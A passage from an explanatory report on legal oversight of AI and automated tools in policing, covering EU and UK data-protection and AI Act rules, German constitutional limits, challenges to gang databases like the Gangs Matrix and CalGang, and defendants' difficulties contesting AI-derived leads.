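The SCHUFA judgment interprets the GDPR, but Article 11 uses nearly the same words, so a court would probably read "decision" in the same way. It may be harder to show that the facts are similar. Reviewers in passenger units dismissed 81% of the software's flags in 2019, which makes it difficult to argue that a flag determined what happened to a traveller. Spanish police accept about 95% of VioGén's domestic violence scores, which is much closer to how the banks treated SCHUFA's scores. The override rate could therefore be good evidence of whether a score counts as a decision, although it is poor evidence of whether reviewers are right.

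The gap that worried the judges may also be smaller in policing. When a force runs its own tool, the same organisation produces the score and acts on it, so a court can ask it for the explanation. The gap widens again if another agency sends the force a list, or if the supplier refuses to reveal how its software works.

A force can stay outside Article 11 altogether by having a person decide. PANELFIT, a set of data-protection guidelines, quotes advice to this effect from the Article 29 Working Party, a former group of EU regulators. It said that an organisation with no legal basis for a fully automated decision can still use profiling if it significantly increases human intervention. This is reasonable if the person really decides. But LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, notes that under data-protection law, human review helps determine whether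 a decision is solely automated and is also something an organisation may have to provide. By reviewing Daniel Marsh's burglary link, the analyst could therefore take the decision outside Article 11 and remove Marsh's right to demand a review.

### Which police tools the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not generally ask whether a machine decided alone. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and an annex to the Act lists the uses that qualify. For police, these include tools that:

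- assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- work as lie detectors;
- evaluate the reliability of evidence;
- assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, or assess people's personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
- profile people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

The Act bans tools that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will offend. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts about a crime.

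The European Commission's 2021 proposal had a further entry for "crime analytics", meaning software that searches large data sets about people for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. Much intelligence analysis fits this description. National governments removed the entry from their version in 2022, and it is not in the final list.

The removal matters less for a tool that scores named people. Software that compares Marsh's record with a series of burglaries is profiling him, so it remains high-risk. A tool that compares burglaries only with one another may fall outside the list, although its results could later lead the police to Marsh. A lawyer could argue that comparing offenders' habits is still profiling, since it assesses an unidentified person's behaviour.

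One exemption also distinguishes between deciding and preparing. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and performs only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment. A program that puts reports into a standard format would probably qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.

*AI Adrift* (Stoykova, 2026) reports on a seminar at the University of Groningen that brought together lawyers, police and data scientists. It warns that even a low-risk tool such as a case summariser can direct investigators towards particular facts or suspects, and that a tool's use can gradually become riskier without anyone noticing. It proposes applying high-risk safeguards to seemingly low-risk tasks. That would be burdensome for a program that standardises dates, but it makes sense for a summary that officers use to decide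 whom to stop.

### What the Act gives the overseer and the affected person

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppliers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and reject the system's output, and stop the system. A separate duty requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

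When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally verify the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The two-person rule does not apply to linkage tools.

Article 86 of the Act gives an affected person a right to an explanation. This right is broader than Article 11 because it covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even if a person had the final say. The police would have to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. But the right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and EU or national law can restrict it. Stoykova doubts that an explanation is enough in criminal cases, where a defendant needs to challenge and cross-examine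 the evidence.

The person also has to know that a system was used before they can ask about it. Organisations must usually tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. For police, the AI Act applies the directive's rules on informing people, which let countries delay or withhold the information to protect an investigation.

Outsiders will not learn much from the EU's register of high-risk systems either, because police systems go into a secure, non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Marsh's lawyer could not use the register to find out which linkage tool the local force has bought.

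None of the high-risk duties applies to police tools yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed most of them. The duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this includes the uses in the annex. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the same annex and will probably have little effect before then. According to the overview *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the new law did not suspend any rule already in force, so the ban on predicting crime solely from profiling still applies.

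Public authorities may have longer to bring older systems into compliance. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030 for existing high-risk systems. Stoykova's example of such a system is RisCanvi, a tool for assessing the risk of reoffending that Catalonia has used since 2009.

### What British police must do

*Crime and Policing Bill* (Katz, 2026), a letter from a government whip to another member of the House of Lords, explains that the UK's version of the GDPR does not cover police work on crime. The main rules for that work are in Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Part 3's provisions on automated decisions, and the new ones came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

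Under the old rule, police could not make a significant decision by automated means alone unless the law required or authorised it. They now need legal authority or the person's explicit consent only if the decision relies at least partly on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* objected to the equivalent change in general data-protection law because the change removed a right for every decision that does not use such data.

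A decision is "solely automated" if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. If a solely automated decision has an adverse legal effect or a similarly serious adverse effect on someone, the police must tell that person about it and let them make representations, get a human to intervene, and contest the decision.

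However, police can set all four safeguards aside when this is necessary to avoid, for example, obstructing an investigation or prejudicing the detection of crime. They must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This duty could help someone like Marsh because it applies even if he never hears about the link, but he cannot then tell the reviewer that he sold the van. The Act does not require the reviewer to come from outside the unit or to look for information that the unit did not already have.

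Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that treat particular kinds of human involvement as meaningful or not. They could use this power to rule out a quick click on "accept", but also to approve a fairly superficial check.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, defines a decision in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), as a conclusion that is reached after analysis and may influence action or engage a person's rights. A link score would easily meet that definition. The argument would then be about whether the score's effects were significant and what the human did.

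The draft expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to review every decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and designing the system does not count as involvement in its decisions.

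Police cannot rely on this draft directly because the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers only the UK GDPR and refers police to a separate guide. That guide, the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, is under review and still sets out the old rule. It rejects "a token review" and requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. It also describes solely automated decisions with an adverse outcome as rare in law enforcement, which is true only if the people who review the outputs are meaningfully involved.

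Regulations in force since 12 May require the regulator to write a code on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, describes the code as non-binding and indicates that it must cover Part 3 as well as the UK GDPR.

The government also points to softer commitments. Katz writes that every chief constable has signed an AI Covenant, which requires forces to have processes that keep officers from accepting AI outputs uncritically. The planned public registry is meant to list each tool's purpose, risks, mitigations and accountable officer, which is far more than the EU will publish about police systems. But the 2025 Act also removed the requirement for police to log why staff looked up or disclosed someone's data, according to the ICO's *The Data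 Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025). Someone tracing how a weak link spread through a force may therefore find out who opened it but not why.

### The German court's different question

German constitutional law protects people even before anyone makes a decision about them. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police automatically analyse stored data. Hesse was already doing this with Palantir software. The Court held that combining stored data interferes with people's constitutional right to control information about themselves, because the analysis can produce new knowledge about them. This interference is separate from that caused by collecting the data, and it happens whether or not an officer acts on the result.

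The more intrusive the analysis, the more justification the police need. Searching a few burglary reports by place and date is fairly mild. Using software to build a picture of someone from witness statements, phone records and old case files is much more serious, partly because it can bring in victims and bystanders. Police may use very intrusive analysis only when there are specific signs of danger to something as important as life or liberty. A legislature that wants a lower threshold has to restrict the data or the methods. The Court was particularly cautious about self-learning systems, whose errors may be hard to detect.

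Both laws failed because they set too low a threshold for far-reaching analysis aimed at preventing crimes. The Court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own temporarily, under tighter conditions. Hesse rewrote its law later that year. Bavaria adopted such a power in 2024 and Baden-Württemberg in 2025, and civil rights campaigners have challenged Bavaria's law in the same court. The ruling has led states to write more detailed laws but has not stopped the spread of this kind of software.

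### The rules applied to one ranked list

Whether the law treats Marsh's score as a decision depends largely on what the analyst did before putting Marsh's name in the briefing. The table compares an analyst who copies every name on the list with one who investigates each link first. It assumes that repeated stops affect Marsh significantly, which the police might dispute.

| Duty | Analyst copies the list | Analyst investigates each link |
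|---|---|---|
| EU directive: limits on automated decisions | Probably apply | Do not apply |
| EU directive: no discriminatory profiling | Applies | Applies |
| AI Act: design for oversight, competent overseers | Apply from December 2027 | Apply from December 2027 |
| AI Act: explanation on request | Applies in principle, unless the law restricts it | Same |
| UK: information, representations, intervention, contest | Probably apply, but police can claim an exemption | Do not apply |
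| UK: reconsideration by a person | Applies if police claim the exemption | Does not apply |

In the first column, the police could argue that an analyst was involved, but the score in effect determined the names. The SCHUFA judgment supports Marsh on this point, though British courts do not have to follow it because it came after the UK left the EU. If officers had only checked his records, he would struggle to show a significant effect, and most of the duties that depend on a decision would not apply.

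An analyst who glances at each name for ten seconds and removes one in 20 is harder to classify. The force can cite the removals as proof that the analyst was involved. Marsh would have to show that the glance did not amount to an assessment, and the force holds nearly all the evidence on this, including how long the analyst spent on his file. Under either system, he would first have to find out about the score.

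Police have no duty to review individual links that lead to no action against anyone. While those links stay in the database, only general duties apply to them, such as keeping personal data accurate.

### Is a duty to review a duty to review well?

A human review could satisfy every item in the ICO's draft guidance and still miss most of a tool's errors. Suppose the tool produces 100 false links. A reviewer who accepts them all without opening a file is plainly doing a token review. But a reviewer with training and authority could spend ten minutes on each link, reread the reports that the tool used, and catch only five, so 95 false links would still reach officers.

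The law mostly regulates how people conduct a review and sets very few requirements for how many errors they should catch. Article 14 of the AI Act has the most promising wording, since it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but it does this by setting out what suppliers must make possible for the overseer. Suppliers must declare a system's accuracy, but no equivalent rule requires anyone to measure the accuracy of the people who check it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, as the College of Policing acknowledges in its advice to analysts. The Court of Justice's passenger-data ruling did not set an acceptable error rate either.

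Regulators consider reviewers' behaviour to some extent. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes an early ICO view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the system. This view would cover the first reviewer but, like a target override rate, could encourage staff to reject good links. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

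There are reasons for the law not to fix the share of errors that reviewers must catch. A fixed share would be hard to enforce when nobody knows who committed most of the burglaries, and a share that is adequate for a records check could be far too low for an arrest. A legislature could instead require police to test reviewers with known errors before they use a tool, and to publish the results where secrecy allows. Neither the AI Act nor the new British rules require this.

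British equality law comes closer to requiring such evidence, at least for discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Part of the force's defence was that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges found this insufficient because people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces. They held that the force had breached its equality duty by not doing all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. That duty applies to public authorities whether or not a machine's output counts as a decision, so Marsh's neighbours could use the same argument against an untested linkage tool.

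## How can a person recorded in police intelligence contest the record?

Daniel Marsh cannot contest a police intelligence record until he finds out that it exists, whereas his neighbours can object to a linkage tool without knowing whom it has listed. Police rarely tell people that they hold a record on them, and if Marsh asks, their reply may not reveal whether he has one.

### Refusing to confirm or deny

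Police sometimes decline to say whether they hold intelligence on a person, to protect sources, methods and live investigations. A drug dealer who learned that police had opened a file on him the day after he quarrelled with his cousin could guess who had talked. If every member of a gang asked whether police held intelligence on them, the gang could work out which members the police had missed. A suspect who knew about an investigation could destroy evidence.

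Refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists protects secret intelligence only if police also refuse when they hold nothing. Suppose 1,000 people ask, and the force has sensitive intelligence on 50 of them. If it refused only those 50 and told the rest that it held nothing, every refusal would confirm that a record exists. If it refuses everyone, each person still knows only that there is a 5% chance the force has sensitive intelligence on them. But the other 950 people then don't get the reassuring answer they could have had.

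This reasoning is convincing for informants and live investigations, but it weakens as a record ages, and a force can give the same reason to hide its own mistakes. It also doesn't justify withholding everything, since police can usually disclose a conviction, or a crime the person reported, without revealing any intelligence.

### The formal route

In an invented example, a mechanic named Owen Pryce services motorcycles for members of what the police call the Mill Lane group. An officer writes in a report that several members were at the workshop "with Pryce, who looks after their bikes". Software that extracts relationships from the report lists Pryce as a member of the group, and an analyst copies this into the intelligence database without opening the report. This mistake is plausible, since 45% of the links of this kind that the German prototype proposed were wrong.

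Over the next two months, officers stop Pryce four times and ask him about the group, so he suspects he is on file. In Britain, he can contest the record under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The Law Enforcement Directive gives people in the EU similar rights.

He starts with an access request. He is entitled to know whether the force is processing data about him and to receive a copy, normally free and within a month. Listing the dates and places of the stops would help staff find the records.

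The force can restrict this right for part or all of the record when that is necessary and proportionate, for example to avoid prejudicing the detection of crime or to protect another person. It must normally tell Pryce that it has restricted his rights and why, but it need not do so if the explanation would reveal what it is withholding. He might receive the records of the four stops and a statement that the force holds nothing else it is required to disclose. That statement would be true whether or not the database lists him as a gang member. The force must record its reasons, and the Information Commissioner can ask to see them.

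Pryce can ask for a correction anyway, because the Act does not require him to have seen the record first. He could write that any entry describing him as a member of the group is wrong, explain what he does for a living and enclose his invoices. The force must correct inaccurate data and erase data that it holds unlawfully. If he disputes an entry and nobody can establish whether it is accurate, the force must restrict its use. The force must also report any correction, erasure or restriction to everyone who received the data, which it can do only if it knows who they are.

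Pryce's last step before going to court is to ask the Information Commissioner to check, on his behalf, whether the force was entitled to withhold the data or refuse the correction. The Commissioner can see material that Pryce cannot, and must tell him whether the police acted lawfully. In the EU, a supervisory authority only has to tell the person that it has carried out all the necessary checks. That reply doesn't reveal whether there was a record or whether police changed it. In a Belgian case in 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that people must be able to challenge this kind of reply in court.

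An official who checks only whether the secrecy was justified could easily leave the error in place, because a file on a violent gang can be properly secret and still have the wrong people in it. Pryce should therefore send his invoices to the regulator too, and ask it to compare any entry about him with the original report. His other options are poor, because secrecy would also weaken the AI Act's right to an explanation if he lived in the EU, and the rules on disclosure to defendants would help only if police charged him.

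### Facts and assessments

Under the Data Protection Act, data are inaccurate if they are incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact. Some of the data police might hold on Pryce fit that definition much better than the rest.

| Entry | How Pryce could contest it |
|---|---|
| Group members visited his workshop on 4 May | Show that the workshop was closed that day |
| The group includes Pryce (extracted by software) | Have someone compare it with the officer's sentence |
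| An untested source says he stores drugs | Deny it, though the entry asserts only that somebody said so |
| An analyst thinks he probably helps the group | Attack the facts behind the opinion, if he can learn them |
| Medium risk | Dispute the inputs or the scale, if he can learn them |

The record of an assessment can be accurate even if the assessment is badly mistaken, because the analyst did hold that opinion. Pryce might persuade the force to add his objection to the file, but he would find it much harder to change the analyst's mind by using a right to correct facts.

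The Act also requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. This makes another force reading the file less likely to mistake an opinion for an observation, but it doesn't require anyone to have good reasons for the opinion. The term "personal assessments" also doesn't fit software output very well. For example, "The group includes Pryce" is a machine's interpretation of a sentence, though it looks like a fact on the analyst's screen. The force should label it as an inference and keep a link to the sentence so that it can be corrected quickly. Any opinion that an analyst had based on it would still need reconsidering.

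### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

Two gang databases provide the best-documented evidence on what happens when people contest intelligence records, though neither case is mainly about AI. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) set up the London database after the 2011 riots. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Metropolitan Police Gangs Matrix* describes it as a database of intelligence related to alleged gang members.

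Each person on the Matrix had one score for the likelihood of causing harm and another for the likelihood of suffering it, both graded red, amber or green. Zilka, Sargeant and Weller describe the scores as automated in *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), relying on an Amnesty International report, but they found no further details. The inputs included arrests, convictions and intelligence such as social media use, according to Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix*.

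Amnesty took its concerns to the regulator in October 2017. In November 2018 the regulator issued an enforcement notice that gave the Met six months to comply with the law (Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*). The regulator found that the Met had failed to distinguish victims from perpetrators and had shared too much information with other organisations (IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws*). According to OnLondon's *Met Police slammed for multiple and serious failures*, the Met had also applied its model inconsistently and had lacked effective central governance for several years. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had taken off the Matrix, so removal did not necessarily end the monitoring.

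According to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*, the Met later removed 374 people but maintained that the database had saved lives. The campaign group Liberty then brought a legal challenge for the organisation UNJUST UK and Awate Suleiman, a musician who had spent years trying to find out whether he was on the Matrix. The Met settled in November 2022. It accepted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully, in breach of the right to private and family life, and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people it had assessed as low risk. In February 2024 it replaced the Matrix with a Violence Harm Assessment, which is meant to identify violent offenders instead of gang members.

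The scores seem to have been a secondary problem. The regulator objected mainly to how the Met decided whom to list, what it recorded about them and who received the information. Someone whose score was lowered from red to green would still have been on the Matrix, as the removal of many low-risk people in 2022 confirms. The large removals resulted from a regulator's intervention and a lawsuit that addressed the whole database. Individual requests would have achieved the same result slowly, even if everyone had known to make one.

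### CalGang

CalGang is a database that California police forces use to share intelligence on suspected gang members. Officers enter the information themselves from sources such as arrest reports and notes of street interviews. The official accounts mention no automated scoring, so CalGang is evidence about contesting records made by people.

*The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (California State Auditor, 2016) examined the records of 100 people at four police agencies. The agencies lacked adequate support for including 13 of these people in the database, and for 131 of the 563 criteria they had recorded. One man's entry said he had admitted gang membership when he was booked into jail, but the jail's file showed that he had denied it and asked to be housed with ordinary prisoners. A search of the whole database found 42 people whose recorded age at entry was under one year, including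 28 listed for supposedly admitting gang membership.

Three agencies admitted using CalGang for employment or military screening, which is against the rules, and the auditors found at least four appeal cases in which CalGang supported expert opinions on gang membership. Yet police told the auditors that being listed had little impact, because CalGang only points officers to other documents.

California has since given people a much clearer right to challenge an entry than Pryce has. Police must notify a person and explain why before adding them to a shared gang database, unless this would compromise an active investigation or a child's safety. The person can ask the agency to remove them. If it refuses, a penal code provision reproduced by FindLaw lets them petition a court to order the removal. The agency must then prove gang membership by clear and convincing evidence.

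Very few people have used this right. The figures below come from the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Annual Report on CalGang for 2018* and its reports for 2020 through 2024. The reporting years end in the autumn.

| Year | Records at end | Removal requests | Granted | Court petitions decided | Records that expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 88,670 | 53 | 11 | 3 | 18,587 |
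| 2020 | 45,336 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 11,455 |
| 2021 | 34,163 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 10,668 |
| 2022 | 24,031 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 9,197 |
| 2023 | 19,146 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 6,743 |
| 2024 | 13,691 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 7,137 |

In these six years, people made 164 requests and agencies granted 31, or 19%. The courts decided six petitions. If 13% of the records in 2018 lacked support, as in the auditors' sample, about 11,500 entries would have been open to challenge that year. Agencies granted 11 requests that year. The comparison is rough because the sample was small and covered only four agencies, but very likely people challenged only a small fraction of the unsupported entries.

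Some entries presumably went unchallenged because they were correct. But Daily Journal's *Navigating evidence in CalGang petitions for removal* attributes the low numbers largely to people not knowing that police had listed them, and most of the 2018 records predated the duty to notify adults. The procedure could also be so intimidating that an innocent person might reasonably prefer to stay on the list. Voice of San Diego's *Few People Have Successfully Removed Themselves From State Gang Database* (2019) describes an Urban Peace Institute report that found some agencies had no policy for handling requests, while others required an in-person interview with gang-unit sergeants.

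Going to court did not necessarily overcome the secrecy either. According to Courthouse News, a San Diego man named Simmons lost his petition after the judge met the city's lawyers in private and relied on privileged information that neither Simmons nor his lawyer saw.

Expiry dates removed far more records than challenges did. CalGang deletes an adult's record after five years and a child's after three unless police add new grounds. Over the six years in the table, this removed about 63,800 records, or roughly 2,000 for every request that an agency granted. Expiry applies to right and wrong entries alike and leaves the wrong ones in place for years, but it works even for people who never learn that they are listed.

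Official audits have also done more to correct records than individual requests have. In 2024 state auditors checked 743 individual records and failed 15 of them (2%), compared with about 16% in 2020. They also audited 615 gangs and found that 154 did not qualify. When a gang fails, police must delete the gang and its members from the system, so one finding can remove people who never complained.

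The same reports weaken the case for withholding notice from everyone. In 2024, agencies added 1,600 records and withheld notice only four times to protect an active investigation. Gang membership may be easier to disclose than intelligence such as an informant's tip, and the count depends on what agencies report. Even so, British police could probably tell many more people about their records than they do.

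### Stopped for a suspicious journey

Some American drivers are stopped because of an intelligence output they are not told about. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a network of cameras that record number plates and an algorithm that flags vehicles by origin, destination and route. Federal agents can pass a flag to local police, who find a traffic violation and pull the driver over. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the traffic violation hides the tip. One sheriff's deputy testified that he normally wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports to acknowledge a tip without saying much about it. According to former officials, the Border Patrol has proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its cameras.

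Contesting the ticket therefore doesn't challenge the reason police chose to stop the driver. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who delivered parcels to families in Mexico, was driving at 50 mph in a 45 mph zone in Texas when an officer stopped him at the Border Patrol's request. Police found no contraband but arrested him over the cash he was carrying. Prosecutors never charged him, and his employer estimates it spent $20,000 on lawyers. He could have proved he was driving at 45 mph without learning why police had picked him out.

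Alek Schott, who sold oilfield equipment, eventually learned why deputies in Bexar County, Texas, had stopped him in March 2022. They held him for 76 minutes while they questioned him and searched his truck, but found nothing. STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver's Rights* (2026) reports that, according to court records, the stop resulted from a tip about his "one-day turnaround", a kind of short trip that officers sometimes associate with trafficking. Deputy Joel Babb received the tip through a WhatsApp group from a source he knew only as "Kiki". Babb had deleted the chat from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered part of it.

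Schott first complained to the sheriff's office, which by his account found no violation. He then sued, and on 28 September 2026 a federal jury found that the stop, the prolonged detention and the search had violated his rights. Footage from his own dashboard camera was important evidence because it contradicted Babb's claim that Schott had drifted out of his lane. According to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, he also had to show that a county policy or custom had caused the violation. The jury awarded him the $76 he had requested, a dollar a minute.

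The verdict was a success for Schott, whose lawyers plan to ask the court to prohibit such stops. But winning it took four and a half years and required a camera and a public-interest law firm. The verdict also addressed only the conduct of the county's deputies, so it does not require federal agencies to correct any records they hold about his travel or prevent them from flagging him again. Published accounts do not make clear whether software or a person first noticed his trip.

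Even with police records, drivers may be unable to find out why they were stopped. Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance* (2026) describes a driver named Ferranti who obtained records of how police had monitored his car. A lawyer who reviewed them said they were consistent with an officer looking up the number plate or with an alert about a listed vehicle, but he could not tell whether a prediction had prompted the stop.

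Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive* retells an account that Grace Knowles gave the American Civil Liberties Union. She said an officer who stopped her in September 2025 doubted that she had visited New Orleans because the system had no record of her car there. She showed him a pamphlet from a museum she had visited, and he later let her see the map on his screen. She could answer his suspicion at the roadside because he had told her what it was, though disclosure will not always be this easy.

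Nobody has published reliable figures on how often these flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that his team found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

Even the officers who act on a tool's output may not know the grounds for it. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes an immigration officer who testified about a raid that a Palantir tool had prompted. The officer said he did not know what data the tool's recommendations came from, so even a lawyer who questioned him in court could not find out what to contest.

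### Who can challenge a record on someone's behalf?

If the police can't safely tell Pryce about his entry, someone else could review it for him. The possible reviewers differ a good deal in what they can see and what they can order.

| Substitute | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Special advocate | Secret material in one court case | Nothing, but the judge can |
| Data-protection regulator | Individual records and whole systems | Correction, deletion or changes to the system |
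| Policing inspectorate | Files, staff and working practices | Nothing; it makes recommendations |
| State auditors of CalGang | Sampled records and the documents behind them | Removal of records and whole gangs |
| Public register of tools | Each tool's purpose and known risks, but no one's record | Nothing |
| Ethics committee | Projects that police bring to it | Usually nothing; it advises |

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who represents someone in a closed hearing. The advocate could read the officer's report and point out to the judge that it describes Pryce as a mechanic. But advocates generally can't discuss the secret material with the person once they have read it, so Pryce's advocate could not ask him for his invoices. Pryce would also need an existing court case. English civil courts can use the closed procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013 only where disclosure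 would damage national security, which rules out most local intelligence.

The regulator has the best combination of access and power, but it has to know where to look. According to Privacy International, the Met had been running the Matrix since 2012, and the regulator investigated only after Amnesty raised concerns five years later.

Inspectors can find faults that no individual could, as they did when they traced the invented football match in the West Midlands case to Copilot. But they investigated after the damage was done, and they depend on the force or the government to act on their recommendations. An ethics committee can raise objections before a force adopts a tool, but only if the force consults it. Staff in West Midlands had apparently used Copilot without authorisation, so a committee would have had no project to examine.

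A public register helps people ask better questions. If the planned British register shows that Pryce's local force uses software to extract relationships from reports, his solicitor can ask how often the software wrongly identifies gang members. But neither of them would learn from the register that he is listed as one. In the United States, where the plate-reader programme is largely secret, even legislators depend on the press. A letter from Senator Markey's office to the Border Patrol's parent agency cites Tau and Burke's investigation to describe how the programme works.

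For an error like Pryce's, the Californian audits are the most useful model. An outside auditor could take a random sample of 50 links that software had used to list people as gang members, compare each with the sentence it came from, and order the police to delete the wrong ones. The auditor would not need Pryce's help to see that looking after a gang's motorcycles does not make him a member. But if the officer had wrongly written "with Pryce, who rides with them", the link would match its source, and the auditor would need Pryce's account to discover the error.

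## How can a defendant contest an AI-derived lead or finding in court?

If police charged Owen Pryce, the mechanic whom software listed as a gang member, he would gain rights he didn't have when he was only listed in a database. His lawyer could read much of the prosecution's material and ask a judge to exclude unreliable evidence. But these rights mostly concern the evidence prosecutors use at trial, and an intelligence output usually has its effect long before then.

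A lead is information that investigators use to decide where to look next, while a finding is a conclusion that prosecutors offer to the court as evidence. The same output can be either. If facial recognition software suggests a man as a robbery suspect and a detective starts looking into him, the match is a lead. If an analyst testifies that the software matched the man to the robber, the match is a finding, and the defence can ask the analyst how often the software is wrong. Most of the evidence on such challenges comes from American courts and concerns facial recognition and DNA software. The closest example to intelligence analysis is a tool called Cybercheck.

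### How a lead drops out of the file

Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed people who defend clients too poor to pay for a lawyer. One public defender described how police often use a facial recognition search. The software returns a ranked list of faces. An officer picks the most likely match and passes it to the detective on the case, warning that the match is not enough for an arrest. The detective then shows a witness that man's photograph along with five others. If the witness picks him, police arrest him based on that identification.

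When police use a facial recognition search to choose a robbery suspect for a photo array, the jury at trial hears from the eyewitness who picked him out. The defence can argue that the detective ran the array unfairly, but a public defender said most courts had refused to examine the search. The eyewitness's choice doesn't independently confirm the software's match, because an innocent man on the software's list will probably resemble the robber, and the witness may pick him because of that resemblance. A jury that doesn't know about the search can't take this into account.

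A traffic stop can also hide a lead, as it did in Alek Schott's case in Texas. If officers stopped Daniel Marsh's van because of his burglary score and found a crowbar, but cited only a broken tail light for the stop, his lawyer would have no reason to ask about the linkage tool.

Prosecutors in the United States and in England have a duty to disclose material that helps the defence. They can't disclose a search that police never recorded, and a prosecutor who knows about a search may not see why its list of other candidates would help the defence. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, dropped a Phoenix case that had begun with a facial recognition lead. Their office told ABC15 that the technology "is not used to prove a case". That may be true at trial, but someone can still be jailed because of a lead, as Angela Lipps was.

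### What public defenders run into

After interviewing 13 public defenders and four scientists, technologists and legal specialists who work with public defenders, Jin and Salehi grouped the obstacles to contesting AI-derived evidence in court under the practices of police and software companies, the attitudes of judges and jurors, and the shortage of experts.

Some interviewees believed that police deliberately hid facial recognition searches. In other cases, the information was in the file but the lawyer didn't recognise it. For example, a laboratory report might not mention any software but give a statistic that only one type of DNA software produces.

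The records a lawyer needed often did not exist. One interviewee said officers were required to keep only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 results from a facial recognition search. Another asked a company for its bug reports and learned there were none. Companies also claimed their software was a trade secret. One company made experts sign an agreement that, read strictly, would have stopped them from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission.

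Asking a police laboratory to run the software again with different assumptions could reveal the defence's strategy, because some laboratories told the prosecution about such requests.

When a challenge became threatening, prosecutors or the company sometimes withdrew the output, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. Defense lawyers have to do what is best for their client, so they usually accepted such deals. Then nobody learned whether the tool worked, and the next defendant's lawyer had to start again. Withdrawing the output whenever a challenge looks likely to succeed also distorts the tool's record in court, because the vendor can truthfully claim that hardly any judge has rejected it.

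Interviewees thought many judges and jurors saw machines as objective, and that some judges deferred to police and prosecutors. Jurors also struggled with likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is under two explanations. They could easily mistake a very large ratio for near certainty that the defendant was guilty.

Independent experts were hard to find because many people with the right knowledge worked for the government or the companies. In one jurisdiction, courts paid experts only at the end of the case. A lawyer whose office employed its own technical staff called the difference "night and day", but most offices can't afford such staff.

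Jin and Salehi recommend independent tests before police or prosecutors use these tools in criminal cases, better records of how the tools are developed and used, and a role for public defenders in designing the tests. For example, a test of a gunshot detector should include tall buildings and traffic noise if police will use the detector in a big city. They also want lawmakers to take into account tools that shape a case without becoming evidence. That recommendation matters most for intelligence work, because a lawyer who doesn't know that police used a tool can't use its test results to challenge it.

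The study can't show how common these problems are, because it had few participants and Jin and Salehi didn't interview police, prosecutors, judges or software companies. However, court records from the Cybercheck cases document several of the same problems.

### Cybercheck

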